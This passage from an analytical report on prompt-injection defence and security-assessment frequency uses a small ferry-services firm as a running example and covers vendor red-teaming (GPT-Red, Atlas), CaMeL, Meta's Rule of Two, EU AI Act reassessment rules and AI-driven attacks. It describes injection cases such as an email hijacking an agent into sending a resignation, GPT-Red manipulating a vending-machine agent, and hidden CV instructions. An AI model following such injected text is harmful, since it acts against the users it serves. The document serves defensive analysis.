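| Failed attempts in a row | Upper bound from 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | Upper bound from the Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 43.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The Wilson interval approximates the possible results with a bell curve and allows for error in both directions, while the other calculation is exact and considers only the upper limit. Either method is good enough for Tidewell's purposes. Five failed attacks are weak evidence about the attack tested, and 300 are much stronger.

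Both bounds apply only to the kind of attack tested, because p is the success rate of that kind of attack. They don't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet. The AgentDojo simulator has 629 security test cases, and if a defence stopped the attack in every one, the first formula would put p below 0.5 per cent. But Spotlighting let through only about 1 per cent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and a search for new wordings then succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. More fixed tests would have made the 1 per cent estimate more precise, but no closer to 95 per cent.

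### The case that better models will make injection rare

AI companies can reasonably reply that results from 2025 come from tests on old models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, compared with 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8.

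Earlier models had improved steadily. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, without added safeguards, attacks in the browser succeeded in 50.7 per cent of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 per cent against Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5 per cent.

Injection could become rare even if it remains possible. If misleading one company's agent takes weeks of expert work, and the vendor then blocks the method for everyone, a criminal's time is better spent stealing a token or a password, as TeamPCP did.

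The evidence for this view is good but incomplete. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios, and a company's agent may face very different ones. OpenAI's figures are also less encouraging for indirect injection, the form that matters most to Tidewell. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, indirect injection succeeded in 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of attempts against the three GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. One of those models, Sol, failed on only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks.

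Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a similar gap for a later model. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. If indirect attacks succeeded independently of one another, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Buyers cannot use such figures to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because each company chooses its own scenarios, attacks and way of counting. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. *The Attacker Moves Second* undermined the use of good scores on known attacks as evidence of security.

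Outside testers also still report successful attacks. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests based on office work, attacks worked on leading models from every provider covered, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such attacks. Better models have clearly made injection harder, and Tidewell has good reason to prefer a resistant model. But a success rate of 2 or 3 per cent is still too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages and can do serious damage on its own.

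### Attacking one's own product

If fixed tests become outdated, a vendor can keep inventing new attacks and training its model on them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for its web browser's agent, which can click and type for the user.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before choosing a final version. It has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's reasoning.

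In one example, the attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

The automated attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It also used the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

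OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises people to use the Atlas agent without logging in to websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to deal with all their email. The announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't judge how much safer Atlas became.

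OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger successor and gives more figures. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside several defending models, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. Each side therefore had to improve as the other did.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had run. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. This is the main evidence that attacks can succeed more often than they did in the competition. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the humans. If OpenAI took the human figure from the original competition, the attackers had less time with GPT-5.1 than with most of the other models, because the organisers added it partway through. The attackers also did not know which model they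 were attacking.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a real product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

The best argument for this approach is that the vendor can find an attack before criminals do and protect every customer at once. It also seems to work without making the model much less useful. An early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that plants false reasoning in a prompt. Its success rate reached 95 per cent or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no increase in needless refusals.

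A model trained on GPT-Red's attacks should do well against GPT-Red, so the figure of 0.05 per cent for direct attacks, which comes from that attacker, is weaker evidence about a different one. Testers from outside the company are a useful second check, because they are less likely to share the vendor's assumptions. The higher rates for indirect attacks also suggest that training has not removed the weakness. Tidewell could not easily copy the method, because OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it did for some of its largest training runs after a model's initial training.

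### CaMeL: planning before reading

Another response is to assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model and to limit the consequences. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by separating the model that plans a task from the one that reads outside text. Five of the researchers who later broke the twelve defences had helped design it.

Suppose Tidewell's office manager asks her assistant to send a file to the address in a ferry operator's latest email. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only her request and writes a short program for the task. Here, the program would find the email, have a second model read it and extract the address, and then send the file. The second model cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.

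If the email also contains an instruction to forward the payroll, the system does not follow it, because the planning model never receives the instruction and the reading model cannot carry it out or pass it on as a command.

The email could still contain the attacker's address in place of the operator's. The plan would then be right, but the file would go to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A policy checks these labels before each action and allows or refuses it. Tidewell's policy could let the assistant send a public timetable, but not a contract, to an address taken from an outsider's email.

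The best argument for CaMeL is that it does not have to recognise an attack. New wording may deceive the reading model, but the policy still applies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that companies can use CaMeL without retraining the model, which suits those that rent one. It also says that a sandbox that permits email will let a deceived agent send out confidential data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check the message's contents and destination.

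This protection makes the assistant less flexible. The planner must choose the steps before the email is read, so CaMeL is a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever the operator asks". Somebody also has to write the policies. Overly strict ones will make the assistant refuse ordinary work or keep asking for permission, while loose ones will let data leak. Even the simpler restrictions that Isbarov and colleagues tried on code reviewers blocked up to two of five ordinary tasks.

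CaMeL also can't check whether the reading model's report is true. If a candidate's CV misleads that model into writing a glowing summary, the summary still has the correct label and goes to the correct manager. The same applies to a code review that omits a flaw. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the software that enforces it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that the planner's programs use a version of Python with features that make it difficult to check in advance where data may flow. *CaMeLoT* proposes a way to verify such plans before they run.

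### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler restriction, which Microsoft has since recommended for GitHub pipelines. In any one session, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things: process untrusted input (A), access sensitive systems or private data (B), and change something or communicate with the outside (C).

If a task needs all three, Meta says the agent should not work alone. A person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

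Meta's example is an assistant that reads and answers email. A spam message could make it forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The designer can prevent this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders (removing A), by running it on an account with no private data (removing B), or by requiring a person to approve messages to new recipients (restricting C). An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

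A small company can apply the rule without special software or a research team, which is a great advantage. Tidewell could go through its agents in an afternoon and see which ones needed changing. The rule also addresses the most serious attacks whether or not the model improves. Meta presents it as an interim measure until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

Meta gives no measurements of how much damage the rule prevents or how much work it disrupts. It acknowledges that some useful agents will not fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. People may also approve a harmful request without reading it.

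An agent that follows the rule can still give a false answer, because that requires only untrusted input. It can also be hard to tell how many of the properties an agent has. For example, a person had to approve Microsoft 365 Copilot's emails, but EchoLeak sent data out through an image. The rule also covers only a single session. If the agent has a memory, a session that seems to have no untrusted input may still contain some from a planted memory, like the one in the CoSnitch research.

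Tidewell's alert sorter has all three properties. Requiring an analyst to approve every closure would satisfy Meta's rule, but it would also bring back most of the work the agent was meant to save. As a compromise, Tidewell could let the agent close only alerts where a mistake would do little harm, and have ordinary software, which the wording of an email can't influence, decide which alerts those are. This would still break the rule, but an attacker who found wording that always deceived the model could hide only minor alerts. Tidewell could also check the limit by reading a short list of permitted alert types instead of guessing what an attacker might write.

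## How often laws and standards require a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would not require Tidewell to test its alert sorter at any particular interval. The Act's main security requirements apply only to "high-risk" AI systems, which do not normally include cybersecurity tools, code reviewers or office assistants. They would apply if Tidewell sold a product that helped to decide who gets a job.

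### Which systems must meet Article 15

The Act classifies two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers systems for uses that the Act lists, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, mainly where the AI has a safety function.

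Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with faults and errors, for example by having a backup. The cybersecurity requirement concerns outsiders who try to change what a system does. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidential data. Prompt injection is also an attempt to change what a system does, although the article does not mention it. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions in a CV to change the system's output.

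"Appropriate" is a vague standard, but a stricter one might be impossible to meet. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published David C's article on prompt injection, holds that it may never be possible to fully prevent such attacks. A language model can therefore pass an assessment under Article 15 and still be open to injection. The assessor can reasonably ask how much harm the model could do if an injection succeeds.

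No company has yet had to meet these requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them, because the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also removed machinery from the second group. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

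Some companies will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. If a high-risk system complies with that law, and the maker's declaration covers Article 15's requirements, the EU will treat the system as meeting both. This avoids duplicate paperwork. It also means a buyer should check whether the declaration covers attacks on the model as well as ordinary software flaws.

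### Assessment before sale and after a change

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need an outside assessor. Providers of other listed systems check their own documentation and quality controls, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. The procedure does not require a penetration test, so a system may pass without any outsider having tried to attack it.

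Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current customer (SpringLex, 2024). The Act defines a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. The same recital exempts systems that continue to learn after sale if the provider decided in advance how they would adapt and assessed those changes at the start (DATUREX, 2024).

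Laws and standards rarely require a new assessment just because time has passed. A certificate from an outside body lasts at most four years for a system with a listed use and five for a regulated product. A provider's own declaration has no expiry date, but the provider must keep it up to date.

Providers have even more freedom with systems already on the market before the requirements apply. They can keep selling new copies without any assessment under the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies need some arrangement like this because they cannot all redesign their products at once. But it gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone, or to describe a large change as a small one, and an unchanged system can become easier to attack as attackers improve.

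### Three changes to one certified system

Suppose Tidewell starts selling ferry operators a program that ranks applicants for crew jobs. The program uses a rented language model to read each CV and suggest a score. It is high-risk because it is for recruitment. Tidewell assesses it in January 2028, signs the declaration and makes three changes in June.

| Change | Does it need a new conformity assessment? | What could alter the answer |
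|---|---|---|
| A new base model | Very probably | A detailed plan for the switch in the original assessment |
| A connector to the operator's mailbox | Probably | An original assessment that already covered email from outsiders |
| A prompt edited to make summaries shorter | Probably not | An edit that changes who gets a high score, or what the program is for |

The supplier has withdrawn the old base model, so Tidewell switches to its successor. All the test results in Tidewell's documentation are for the old model. The new one may read CVs better and still be easier to mislead, since more capable models were not reliably safer in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Tidewell might avoid a full reassessment if its original one had named the tests that any successor must pass. The definition of substantial modification seems to allow this, because it covers only changes the provider did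 not plan. A regulator might not accept a vague statement that Tidewell would upgrade the model from time to time. The recital's exemption is for systems that keep learning, and this one does not. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and model upgrades are an obvious subject for them.

Tidewell also needs to know when the model changes. Microsoft can change Copilot without asking its customers, and a model supplier may be able to do the same. Under the amended Act, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its model supplier covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Tidewell should use that agreement to demand notice of every new version. The same duty covers suppliers of tools and other components, unless they offer them to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exception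 does not apply to general-purpose models.

The new connector collects applicants' references from the operator's mailbox. The program still does the same job, but anyone who can email the operator can now get text into the model's input, and the model can read more private data. If Tidewell's original assessment covered only CVs, it should treat the connector as a substantial modification. A connector that only reads sailing times from the operator's own database would probably not be one, because it gives the model no text from outsiders and no confidential data.

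The length of an edit to the prompt is a poor guide to whether the system needs a new assessment. Asking for shorter summaries should not affect compliance. Adding "prefer applicants who can start at once" is also a short edit, but it changes the ranking and might disadvantage some groups of people. Telling the program to reject weak applicants itself, rather than rank them for a manager, would arguably change its purpose. Even when an edit is cosmetic and the law does not require a full conformity assessment, Tidewell should rerun its attack tests, because a small change in wording can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably.

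Tidewell makes all three decisions itself, without needing anyone's permission. It should record its reasons, because a national authority can later disagree and impose a fine. If a biometric system has an outside certificate, however, the provider must tell the certifying body about any change that could affect compliance, and that body decides whether a new assessment is necessary. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, but the company deciding whether a new assessment is necessary would also have to pay for it.

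If a ferry operator makes a substantial modification without Tidewell, the operator becomes the provider and must carry out the new assessment. The European Union strengthened Tidewell's duties in this case, so Tidewell would have to give the operator enough documentation to assess the system, tell it about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and provide access for testing. Few ferry operators could do the assessment without this help.

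### Monitoring after sale

The provider of a high-risk system must also monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider needs a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data, and must use the results to check that the system still complies. Under the amendment, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first requirements apply, instead of the mandatory template it originally intended. Each provider can fit the plan to its own organisation. Customers must also monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

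Providers have to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An attack that nobody notices won't be reported. For example, if a job applicant used hidden instructions to raise his score from 60 to 90, the ranking would look normal, and the better candidate who lost the job would have no reason to suspect anything.

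Monitoring matters more because the "substantial modification" rule applies only to changes to the system, and several of the earlier cases involved changes outside it. Skylight's disclosure did not change Cylance's antivirus product, and the files in AIR's skill stayed the same, so a rule like this one would not have required a new conformity assessment in either case. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to review their risks regularly and maintain cybersecurity throughout the system's life, so a provider could not ignore a newly published attack. But these duties include no deadline for testing the system against it.

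### Triggers and intervals in other rules

An attack can trigger reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that learn of active exploitation of a flaw in their product have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product. LiteLLM's October release would fit that description, but the company's duty to report would depend on whether it supplied the library commercially in the EU. Most of the law's other requirements, including regular security tests, apply from 11 December 2027. The law mostly excludes services that run only online.

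ETSI, a European standards body, has published a voluntary baseline for AI security, EN 304 223, based on a British government code of practice. Under the standard, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. Threats should also be reviewed again when someone adds or changes a setting. Tidewell's new connector would therefore need a security review, whatever its status under the AI Act. The edited prompt would at least belong in a record of changes.

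In the United States, NIST began developing control overlays for AI systems in 2025. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system, such as an office assistant or a group of agents. The catalogue includes controls for penetration testing and continuous monitoring, but it lets each organisation set the frequency for many of them. This is sensible because the catalogue has to suit both a small office and a power station. However, a company can choose a frequency as low as once every three years, so a buyer whose supplier says it follows NIST should ask which frequencies the supplier chose.

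FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for American government agencies, has traditionally required providers to scan for known flaws every month and have an independent assessor examine the service every year. Significant changes to the service require additional review. Providers normally have 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw.

SOC 2 reports, which many software buyers request, come in two types. In a Type 1 report, an auditor judges whether a company's controls are suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Type 2 is much stronger evidence, but it covers only a past period. If Cline had held a report for the year to 30 November 2025, that period would have ended three weeks before the company added its issue-sorting agent.

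The evidence in a report can be older than buyers expect. Suppose a supplier's report covers 2026 and appears in February 2027, and the next appears a year later. A customer who checks in January 2028 can be relying on evidence that ended almost 13 months earlier. Suppliers often fill the gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter comes from the supplier, not the auditor.

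| Rule | Who follows it | What triggers a new check or report | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Substantial modification; serious incident | None for self-assessed systems; outside certificates last up to four or five years |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Exploited flaw; severe incident; substantial modification | No fixed testing interval; first warning within 24 hours |
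| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that choose to | Major update; new or changed setting | None |
| NIST overlays | Organisations that choose to, or whose customers require it | The organisation decides | The organisation decides |
| FedRAMP (traditional route) | Cloud providers selling to US agencies | Significant change | Monthly scans and a yearly assessment |
| SOC 2 | Companies whose customers ask for it | None | Usually yearly, by custom |

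A company could follow all six and still have no deadline for retesting its model after a researcher publishes a new way to mislead it.

### How faster attackers shorten the life of a result

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs designed for red-teaming in which AI agents break into systems. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. They can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. LiteLLM's uncancelled master key was exposed for more than four months before an attacker used it, but today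 an attacker might use such a key sooner.

The NCSC also reported that none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Its findings therefore support frequent simple checks, such as looking for exposed keys and missing updates, more than frequent expert tests. However, they concern attacks on organisations generally, not specifically on AI components. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes a similar pattern from the summer, when several companies' models reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials.

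The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week later, took its evidence from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy that followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt to break through the network. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all twelve, at a median cost of $168. OpenAI released the three models between July and November 2026. An assessment that used GPT-5.6 Sol and found this network secure against AI attackers would have been wrong within a few months, though the network had not changed.

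The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than intended. The NCSC cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It still says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and it advises companies to install updates on exposed systems within hours rather than days. FedRAMP has traditionally allowed 30 days. Freely downloadable models will probably reach similar ability during 2027, so criminals would not need access to the leading companies' products.

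*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding and fixing many more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This does not contradict the findings published three weeks later, because attackers can use AI more often, and succeed with old weaknesses, without exploiting the newly discovered flaws at the same rate.

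Testing more often can only partly make up for faster attackers. Even with daily checks, a new weakness stays open for twelve hours on average, and an attacker may need only minutes. The NCSC's first recommendation is therefore to connect fewer systems to the internet, which helps no matter when the next check is due.

### What continuous assessment costs

Many of the people who argue for continuous testing also sell it. An article in IT Brief UK argued that a yearly penetration test can go out of date within days, and promoted testing as a subscription service. In another article there, Keith Poyser of Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests, compared an untested defence to a burglar alarm that nobody has tried, and concluded that testing can never stop. Wedgbury and Parsons (2025) argued for "always-on" security in *Traditional pentesting is dead*, a presentation for their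 employer, the assurance company LRQA.

Their main point is right, as Cline's pipeline and AIR's skill both showed. But that doesn't mean traditional tests are obsolete, or that a company should buy the most frequent service on offer. Wedgbury and Parsons list compliance, insurance and directors' confidence among the reasons companies commission tests. A company that tests mainly to satisfy an insurer could leave a continuous service's findings unread too.

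More frequent runs produce more false alarms. Suppose Tidewell has 200 automatic checks, each with a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm per run. One run a year produces about two false alarms, while daily runs produce about 730. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 243 hours, or about six weeks of work for one of Tidewell's two analysts. After a few months, the analyst may start closing alarms without looking properly and miss a real one.

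Another difficulty is that language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose an attack on Tidewell's recruitment program has a true success rate of 2 per cent, and Tidewell tries it 50 times a month. Even if nothing changes, about 36 per cent of months will show no successes and about 26 per cent will show two or more. A rise from none to two is therefore weak evidence that the program has become less secure. Tidewell could try the attack 500 times a month instead, but would pay for ten times as many model calls.

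Frequent automatic tests also tend to check only for attacks their designers already know about. A fixed set of checks, however often Tidewell ran it, would have missed both Khan's route through Cline's shared cache and Taler's use of Bing unless somebody had thought of them first. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's are making this less of a problem. According to Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, defenders still can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can risk its agent crashing a server by mistake, but a crash caused by Tidewell's own agent would interrupt the company's ferry bookings.

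None of this evidence measures whether companies that test more often suffer fewer or less serious breaches. The NCSC's findings are about what attackers do, and Zero Energy compared models rather than testing schedules. A fair comparison would be difficult because companies that test every week probably also install updates sooner and employ more security staff. They may also discover more breaches because they look for them, which would make frequent testing appear harmful. A better study would randomly assign similar companies different testing schedules and then count successful attacks, including those discovered later.

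Tidewell has to choose without such a study. Checks for exposed keys and missing updates take little enough effort to run every day, and a small set of injection tests can run whenever the model, a connector or a prompt changes. An expert review is better done once a year and after large changes such as the new mailbox connector, with enough time to study how the parts fit together. RAND's guide draws a similar distinction, placing monitoring for unusual behaviour only in the deployment and operation stages, when there is a running system to watch.
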